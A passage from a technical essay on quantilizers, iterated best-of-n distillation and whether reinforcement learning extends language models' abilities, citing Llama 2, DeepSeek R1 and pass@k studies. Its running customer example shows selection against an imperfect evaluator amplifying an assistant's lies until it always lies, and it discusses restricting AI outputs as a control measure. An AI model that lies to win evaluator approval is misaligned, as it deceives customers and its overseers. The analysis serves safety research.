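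They tested the simpler idea on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile appeared to be worth 1 but was worth nothing, while each goal tile was worth 0.9. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs, and I have no need of a human baseline here because none of the agents imitates anyone:

| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning (ordinary reinforcement learning) | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
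| Softmax (random at every step) | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Even pick among goal and corrupt tiles | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

With two or four goal tiles, the quantilizers came close to an even pick. With one goal tile, two of the three quantilizers fell far short of an even pick, so the trained agents evidently favoured the corrupt tile. Results also varied widely between runs, because an agent that picks the corrupt tile stays there.

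The design lacks the safety of imitation because its agent explores every state, including any that a person would avoid. Its guarantee depends on how many states are corrupt, not on what people do.

### Kosoy's limit on states

Vanessa Kosoy's quantilal control restores the human reference policy and limits how much more often the system visits each state. Let Z_π(s) be the share of time that policy π spends in state s, with later steps counting for less. Every state may carry a hidden penalty, which averages at most 1 over the states a person visits. If η is the weight on that penalty, the policy with the best worst case maximizes

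average reward − η × (largest value of Z_π(s) / Z_person(s) over all states).

The ratio appears because the worst possible penalty applies only in the state that the system visits most often relative to people. If people spend 1% of their time in that state and the system spends 20%, a penalty of 100 there averages 1 for people and 20 for the system.

A system can therefore select strongly at every step if it ends up in states that people often reach. Suppose the states record only how satisfied the customer is, and people satisfy half of their customers. An assistant that satisfies every customer at most doubles the time spent in the satisfied state, even if selection makes its exact wording 100,000 times as likely. If the states also record a completed swindle, which people reach once in 100,000 conversations, an assistant that always completes one receives a penalty of 100,000η.

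The protection depends on what the states record. Harm from a combination of replies goes unnoticed if no state records the combination. If every state records the full history, each sequence has its own state, and the limit applies to whole sequences again.

Kosoy proved that the best policy need depend only on the current state and the time, or only on the state if the weight on future steps shrinks at a constant rate. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it may have to choose actions at random. Its guaranteed value changes continuously with the rewards and probabilities, and approaches a limit as the distant future gains weight.

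The calculation is a linear program whose unknowns are the share of time spent on each action in each state, and a number M. The shares must be consistent with how actions lead from state to state, and no state's total share may exceed M times its share under the person's policy. The program maximizes average reward minus ηM. Kosoy first showed how to approximate the best policy in polynomial time, and *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) extended this to an exact solution. Both methods assume that the designer knows the environment and the person's policy. Neither is practical when the states are conversations, because there are far too many possible conversations to list.

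### Training on the winners

Selection can also accumulate in the model itself. Let F(x) be the probability that one output scores at most x. The best of n outputs scores at most x only if all n do, which has probability F(x)^n. If training copies this distribution exactly, the next best-of-n gives (F(x)^n)^n = F(x)^(n²), and after k rounds the result is

F(x)^(n^k),

which is best-of-n^k from the original model. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, use this identity to get the effect of a large n from a series of small ones.

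In the customer example, exact rounds of best-of-4 give:

| Round | Equivalent n | Lies | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% | 5.19 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.4% | 5.60 |
| 2 | 16 | 1.6% | 5.73 |
| 3 | 64 | 6.2% | 1.30 |
| 4 | 256 | 22.6% | −16.4 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 64.1% | −61.2 |

Comparing each model only with the previous one understates the total change. When ties are negligible, ten rounds of best-of-4 produce a model with a KL divergence of 12.9 nats from the original, but the divergences between successive models are 0.64 nats each and sum to only 6.4.

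Sessa and colleagues also show that best-of-n is the optimal policy for a KL-penalized reward that depends only on an output's rank, with a penalty weight of 1/(n − 1). Repeated rounds therefore shrink the penalty for moving away from the original model. After ten rounds of best-of-4, its weight is below one in a million. They conjecture that using ranks makes the method harder to exploit, but this does not protect against a lie that already ranks first.

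Selection compounds in the same way if a quantilizer takes the top tenth of each new model's outputs, but not if the threshold is fixed. Once the model has learned to copy only the outputs that pass a fixed threshold, everything it writes passes, and further rounds with the same scores change nothing. The density ratio stays at 1/p, where p is the original pass rate.

### Imperfect copies, new scores and old data

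In practice, training only approximates the selected distribution. Fine-tuning on the winners minimizes the KL divergence from the selected distribution to the model, which encourages the model to cover every kind of winner but can spread its probability too widely. Minimizing the divergence in the other direction concentrates the model on likely winners and can destroy variety. When Sessa and colleagues trained a small model to summarize text with n = 8, minimizing a mixture of the two divergences brought the model close to the selected distribution by both measures. Fine-tuning on winners alone improved the rank of the model's scores least.

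Copying errors also become candidates in the next round. If the first of ten best-of-4 rounds introduces a high-scoring error that appears in one of every 100,000 outputs, the remaining nine could multiply that frequency by up to 262,144, enough for the error to appear in most outputs. Limits based on the original human distribution don't cover such an error.

The identity no longer holds if the scores change between rounds, which can help or hurt. In the customer example, a check of 1,000 replies would find about one lie before training and 16 after two rounds, so people who check facts between rounds have a better chance of correcting the evaluator. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes a loop without that correction. The loop starts with selected examples of reasoning and judging. Each model then judges its own reasoning steps, and the next model is trained on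 those preferences. If a model comes to prefer a persuasive mistake, the next model may learn both the mistake and the preference.

Random scoring errors can make repeated selection favour worse solutions, even when the errors average out to zero. The cross-entropy method, an older optimization technique, repeatedly samples solutions, keeps the top scorers and shifts its distribution towards them. *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* (Goschin, Weinstein and Littman, 2013) shows that with noisy scores this favours solutions whose scores have a high quantile, not a high average. For example, suppose 90% of solutions always score 5 and the rest are gambles that score 10 a fifth of the time and zero otherwise. If each round keeps the top tenth, the share of gambles grows from 10% to 20%, 40%, 80% and then 100%, and the average score falls from 4.7 to 2. A language model trained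 on its highest-scoring answers could learn to make risky guesses in the same way.

Mixing in outputs from the original model slows the drift. If they make up a share h of each round's training data, the largest density ratio after a round is at most

(1 − h) × n × (the previous ratio) + h.

With best-of-4 and 50% human data (h = 50%), lies in the customer example still more than double in each of the first four rounds and level off at about 46%. With 80% human data, they never exceed four times their original rate. A small share of human data therefore doesn't restore a useful limit.

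### From Llama 2 to current practice

Developers can draw several outputs from a model, keep the best or those that pass a test, and train on them as if they were demonstrations. One round of this is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and expert iteration repeats it with each new model. Best-of-n distillation trains a model to match the whole distribution of selected outputs.

Meta trained Llama 2, a family of chat models from 2023, over several rounds of selection. The largest model wrote multiple answers to each prompt, a reward model chose the best, and both the largest and smaller models were trained on the chosen answers. Meta kept collecting human comparisons of the latest models' answers so that the reward model would stay accurate as the chat models changed. At first, each round used only the previous model's outputs, and the third version became worse at writing rhyming poems.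 Meta then added the best outputs from earlier rounds to the training data.

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, combined selection with reinforcement learning. The developers sampled answers from a partly trained model and kept about 600,000 reasoning examples, discarding answers that were wrong or hard to read. They added about 200,000 other examples, fine-tuned the original base model on the whole set, and ran reinforcement learning again. The earlier selection still affected the new model, even though training restarted from the base model, because the selected answers were in the training data.

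Sessa and colleagues apply repeated distillation to Google's Gemma models. Their method trains a model to match the better of two outputs from a reference model that slowly follows it. This achieved a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than standard reinforcement learning. *Faster WIND* (2024) seeks a more efficient way to reach the point where repeated rounds settle. According to *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026), ordinary repeated distillation reaches that point only after training to convergence. In the customer example, with no pull back towards the original model, the rounds settle on an assistant that always lies.

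*The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) trained a model for three rounds on those of its own programs that launched cleanly. On 25 tasks from families held out of training, the share of programs that launched cleanly rose from 8.8% to 42.2%, with only 4.9 percentage points of the gain coming in the first round. A model that exactly reproduced the passing programs would have reached 100% on the training tasks after one round, so the gradual rise reflects how the model learns and generalizes, not the multiplication that comes from repeating exact best-of-n.

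### Drift and variety

The code experiment gives a rough measure of drift. On the four tasks that the starting model never solved in 32 attempts, it needed 25 to 35 draws to match one draw from the final model, so clean programs for those tasks had become roughly that many times as likely. The starting model had already gone through supervised training, so this doesn't measure the full drift from human-written code.

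The share of tasks solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 84% to 100% by the second round, so selection had not made any of these tasks unsolvable. But this share is a weak measure of variety, because a model that wrote the same working program every time would also score 100%.

Meta measured variety more directly by sampling 25 answers to each of several factual and creative prompts from successive versions of Llama 2. Answers to factual prompts became more alike over the rounds, even at settings that normally increase randomness. This is desirable when a question has one right answer. Answers to creative prompts kept more of their variety. Exact selection would reduce variety far more on open-ended tasks. If all wordings start out equally likely, ten rounds of best-of-4 would shrink the effective number of wordings by a factor of about 390,000.

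Developers can also train a model specifically to supply candidates for best-of-n. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* describes methods that reward the model for the selected answer and still use best-of-n after training. The model learns to mix its best answers with more varied ones, and explores more as n grows. This preserves variety, but the density ratios from training and selection still multiply.

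A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests deliberately using gradual drift. Developers would repeatedly ask a model for the work of a "pretty good" biologist and train it on its own outputs, so that the work it produced as "pretty good" slowly improved. The commenter didn't know whether this would be safer than asking for superhuman work directly. The post's author thought it might be somewhat better, but found it plausible that a continuous path leads from an average human to a very dangerous model.

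## How capable can a system become by selection alone?

Selection can make a proposer's rare successes routine, but it can't return anything the proposer never generates, and the number of proposals needed doubles each time the chance of success halves. The gains can be large when good answers are merely uncommon, but are small when a task needs a long series of unlikely choices, unless the system can check its work along the way.

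### What a thousand draws buy

If the proposer solves a task with probability p, a system with a perfect evaluator needs 1/p draws on average to find a solution, and about 3/p for a 95% chance of finding one. An event with probability p has a rarity of −log₂ p bits, so each extra bit halves its probability. Best-of-n can make an outcome at most n times as likely, so it can reduce rarity by at most log₂ n bits, or about 10 bits for a thousand draws. The limit is about 3.3 bits for a 0.1-quantilizer and 6.6 bits for a 0.01-quantilizer.

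Suppose each draw costs one cent:

| Rarity of a solution | Average draws | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | about 1,000 | $10 |
| 20 bits | about 1 million | $10,000 |
| 30 bits | about 1 billion | $11 million |
| 40 bits | about 1 trillion | $11 billion |
| 60 bits | about 10^18 | $12 quadrillion |

What selection can achieve depends on the combined probability of all the plans that would work. Any particular 500-word reply is extremely unlikely, but one draw is enough to get an ordinary reply because countless wordings would be acceptable.

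Long, original plans are expensive to find by sampling because the probabilities of their unusual choices multiply. If a plan requires ten unusual choices, and a person would make each one time in ten, the whole plan has a probability of one in ten billion. At a cent per draw, finding it costs $100 million on average. With twenty such choices, the cost exceeds the world economy's output over a thousand years. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calls this the "Multiplicative Barrier".

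Faster computers don't help much, because a thousandfold increase in draws adds only 10 bits, enough for three more one-in-ten choices. A better proposer helps far more. If it made each of the plan's ten unusual choices one time in five instead of one in ten, the plan would take about ten million draws instead of ten billion.

### Quantilizers as optimizers with short plans

A critic on the Alignment Forum uses similar arithmetic to argue that quantilizers are a failure. The critic compares a quantilizer with q = 2^−n to an optimizer that always finds the best strategy it can describe in n bits. Each does at least as well as the other, give or take a constant number of bits.

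There are fewer than 2^(n+1) descriptions of n bits or less, so if the base distribution favours short descriptions, the best strategy with such a description has a probability of at least 2^−(n+c), for some constant c. A quantilizer with q = 2^−(n+c) keeps up because it will pick that strategy or one at least as good.

The optimizer does as well because a short program can generate a long pseudo-random list of strategies from the base distribution. The first few times 2^n entries almost certainly include a strategy from the top 2^−n of the distribution, and the optimizer can specify it by its position in the list, which takes about n bits.

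A strategy with a short description, such as "walk to a computer and type in this program", can still have elaborate effects. The critic adds that MIRI had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its inputs and outputs, and was generally dissatisfied with the idea. The critic concludes that a quantilizer fails too if it is just an optimizer with restricted output.

The first half of the argument fails when the proposals come from an imitation of people. It needs a base distribution in which every short program has a reasonable chance of appearing, and people don't write programs at random. Suppose a disastrous program is 40 bits long, but a person would write and run it only once in 2^100 decisions. A perfect optimizer with 40 bits could run it every time. By Taylor's bound, a quantilizer with q = 2^−40 would run it with probability at most 2^−60. The quantilizer would be just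 as unlikely to find a brilliant 40-bit strategy that no person would think of, so it is less capable as well as less dangerous.

The second half still holds if the optimizer also has the imitation policy. Choosing the best of 1,000 human-like drafts amounts to choosing a number from 1 to 1,000, which an optimizer with 10 bits could also do. A tiny q can be dangerous even when the proposals are human. If people would build a dangerous maximizer once in a billion decisions, 30 bits of selection could be enough to make building one the usual choice.

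The constant also matters, because if it is 50 bits, we learn nothing useful from the equivalence about a 0.01-quantilizer, which applies fewer than seven bits of selection. The argument is a good reason not to keep shrinking q in search of superhuman plans, but it isn't a good reason to reject modest selection among things people might do.

### The case for a low ceiling

Carey thinks that systems built to imitate human reasoning can basically only achieve "speed-superintelligence, rather than quality-superintelligence", meaning that they could think as people do, but faster. Selection improves on this somewhat, since the best of many human-like drafts is better than a typical one. But the drafts don't build on one another. If each of a million drafts would take a person an hour, they add up to 114 years of work, but the selected draft contains only one hour of it.

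Byrnes gives a more detailed argument in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026). People who spend twenty years in a field acquire new concepts and use those to acquire more. Byrnes compares this to a reinforcement learning program that starts by playing an Atari game at random and becomes an expert by repeatedly changing its own weights. Suppose a language-model-style imitator observes the program improve over a million steps, and developers then freeze the imitator's weights. Byrnes expects the imitator to copy the play it observed, but not to keep improving over the next ten million moves as the original program would. To do that, it would have to reproduce millions of changes to another system's weights without changing its own.

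Byrnes thinks practical imitators can reproduce what a group of geniuses would do in a minute, but not what the same group would do in a sealed building over a hundred years, when they might found new sciences. In principle, an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could also reproduce the hundred years, by working out the group's learning algorithm and running it.

Several readers objected that a model can write notes to itself. Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which developers remove all linear algebra from a model's training data, then put textbooks on the subject in its prompt. He predicts that the model could not build on the subject. The model passes the text through a fixed number of layers to produce each word, and Byrnes argues that this allows too few successive steps to understand matrices, then matrix multiplication, then the concepts that depend on both. He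 thinks the model's notes don't help, because it has to make sense of them from scratch each time, as it does with the textbooks.

One reader answered that a model runs each new word through all its layers and feeds the result back into the first one, so the number of successive steps isn't fixed. Reinforcement learning might also teach a model to write explanations that suit its own early layers. The same reader doubted that automating AI research would require learning anything as deep as a new field, because so many easier improvements remain. Another reader thought the limit came from the transformer, the standard design for language models, rather than from imitation itself.

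Nobody in the discussion had run the linear algebra experiment, so this part of the dispute is still open. OpenAI's agents found their Navier–Stokes proof six months after Byrnes's post, which makes it hard to argue that AI mathematics has a low ceiling. But Byrnes was writing about imitation, and those agents presumably ran on models trained with extensive reinforcement learning.

If Byrnes is right, best-of-n can't fix the problem, because choosing among a frozen model's drafts doesn't change the model. Developers could train the model on the winning drafts and select again. He doubts this would work either if the models had to come up with the new concepts by themselves.

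### The case for a high ceiling

People rarely have their best ideas, but selection can make them common. If a mathematician would have the key insight in one attempt out of a thousand, a thousand drafts from a perfect imitator would have a 63% chance of including it. An imitator trained on many people can also combine ideas that no single person would know, for example in a plan that needs one trick from chemistry and another from contract law.

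The multiplication problem also shrinks if the evaluator can judge each step separately, as soon as it appears. The plan with ten unusual choices then takes about ten draws per choice, or a hundred in all, instead of ten billion. However, the safety guarantee becomes much weaker, because the limits on density ratios multiply from step to step. The evaluator must also recognize early on which steps will lead to a good result, which is often the hard part of an original plan.

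The best-known example of how far selection can lead is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It started with a network trained to predict expert players' moves, and its search concentrated on moves to which this network gave a high probability. In the second game it played a move that, by its own estimate, a person would have chosen about one time in 10,000. That is only about 13 bits of selection, but a player makes a hundred or more moves in a game, and slightly better choices throughout can add up to play that no person can match.

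AlphaGo is only partly an example of selection from human proposals, because it also needed an evaluator that could rate such a move correctly. DeepMind trained that evaluator on positions from millions of games the program played against itself. Few other tasks allow this kind of training.

The system that gives the best single answer isn't necessarily the best proposer to select from. DeepMind also had a stronger network, improved through self-play, but the network trained on human moves worked better as the proposer for the search, apparently because people's moves are more varied.

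### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches language models to solve new problems or only raises the frequency of solutions they could already produce. If it only raises their frequency, selection could achieve much the same without retraining, and both methods would have the same limit. The usual test is pass@k, the hit rate with k attempts.

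Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Most of the models were Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model was about nine percentage points ahead with 128 attempts.

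Longer training widened the gap. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics problems that it hadn't trained on:

| Training steps | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Another trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once on the 2024 AIME, a competition for American high school students. The original model solved those 19 and four more. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the difference. Yue and colleagues read the original model's reasoning on 25 school mathematics problems it rarely got right, and found at least one sound solution to 24 of them.

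They conclude that reinforcement learning found no fundamentally new ways of reasoning. They contrast this with AlphaGo Zero, a later program that learned Go without any human games and kept improving. Language has vastly more possible moves than Go, so a model has to start from what it learned in pretraining to earn any reward. That starting point may also limit the model, since answers very unlike those it already writes are usually nonsense. Training on the written reasoning of a stronger model did raise the hit rate at every k they tested.

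*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes the decline to continued training on problems the model can already solve. Training typically samples about eight answers per problem. If one of the eight is right, the model probably solves the problem about one time in eight, so 256 attempts would almost certainly include a solution. Further training on that problem can't raise its hit rate at k = 256, but it still makes the model's answers less varied, and solutions to other problems disappear. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, some problems that it had failed 256 times became solvable during training, but a larger number became unsolvable, which hid the gains.

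They then trained only on problems where all eight answers were wrong. On difficult problem sets, the hit rate at k = 256 rose above the original model's. This is surprising because these problems provide no correct answer to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) cites that lack as the reason standard training can't exceed the original model's limits, and proposes working up through a sequence of problems instead. Chen and colleagues' method makes the wrong answers less likely, which leaves more probability for everything else. A refined version solved 63.3% of the 2025 AIME problems within 256 attempts, compared with 53.3% for the original model and 46.7% after standard training. However, there are only 30 problems, so the gain over the original model is three problems.

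Findings about models' internals also conflict. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were negligible early in training and significant by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed the model's outputs but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. Both could be right, since a model might learn new habits of reasoning without getting better at detecting arithmetic errors.

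Part of the disagreement comes from treating "can solve" as a yes-or-no question. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. If training raises its success rate to one in fifty, the problem seems to go from impossible to solvable, although the model could already solve it occasionally. With unlimited attempts, a language model would eventually write every possible answer, so nothing would count as new. A more practical measure is how many bits of rarity training removes, where each bit is a doubling of the success rate. The largest k in these studies, 1,024 attempts, covers only 10 bits, so the studies can't distinguish a 30-bit solution, which appears about once in a billion attempts, from one the model would never find.

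### Tasks with many steps

The evidence that reinforcement learning extends what a model can do is stronger for agents, which act, see the result and act again. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters answered questions using a search tool, with 64 attempts at each. Some questions required two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. The original model solved 77 of 100 such questions, and the trained model solved 81. The trained model solved five that the original had not and failed one that the original had solved. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 22% of the time. On mathematics problems without the tool, both models solved 84.

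Another version of the model learned by imitating expert searches on the same training questions. It solved only 73 of the two-step questions and tried about 15 different search sequences per question, compared with 40 for the original model. Imitating a narrow set of good examples can therefore make a proposer worse to select from.

The clearest results so far come from Zhu, Jin and colleagues in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (November 2026). They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on programming, tool use, database queries and a grid-navigation game. The trained models stayed ahead of the originals up to k = 128.

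Their individual steps were no better, however. When the original and trained 4-billion-parameter models faced identical situations, the trained one chose the better next step in only 47% of programming cases and 43% of navigation cases. After a mistake, it chose the better step about two-thirds of the time in both tasks. Starting from the same faulty program, it succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with 22.9% for the original. The advantage also depended on having enough turns to recover. With only a quarter of the usual turns, the trained model did slightly worse than the original on several tasks.

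In a separate test on command-line tasks, the original model assigned only slightly lower probabilities to the trained model's individual actions than to its own. Yet whole successful runs were about e^228, or 10^99, times as likely under the trained model as under the original. That figure greatly overstates how hard it would be for the original model to succeed, because it counts the exact wording of every step and many other wordings would also work. Still, it is consistent with small differences per action multiplying over a long plan.

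### Selecting without retraining

For single-answer mathematics, a few draws can replace a lot of training if a reliable checker is available. In Chen and colleagues' results on three sets of problems, the most common training algorithm raised single-attempt accuracy by no more than the original model would gain from four attempts and a perfect checker. Choosing one of four attempts amounts to at most two bits of selection. Training still has a practical advantage, because the developer does it once and then needs only one draw per question. It also helps when no reliable checker exists at the time of use.

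Training can even make heavier selection less effective. On OlympiadBench, another set of competition problems, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell from 78.5% with the original model to 68.7% after one standard form of training. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that repeated attempts and reranking are most valuable on problems that the original model rarely solves, and that training can destroy those rare solutions. A developer who plans to draw hundreds of candidates should therefore choose the proposer by its hit rate at that number of draws rather than its accuracy on one.

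For long tasks, training is the better choice, or selection at each step if an evaluator can judge unfinished work. Zhu and colleagues could calculate the exact value of every move in the navigation game, and rewarding good individual steps there made the trained model more reliable when it had few turns. But on realistic tool-use tasks, they found that even a strong language model acting as judge couldn't consistently provide useful scores for individual steps.
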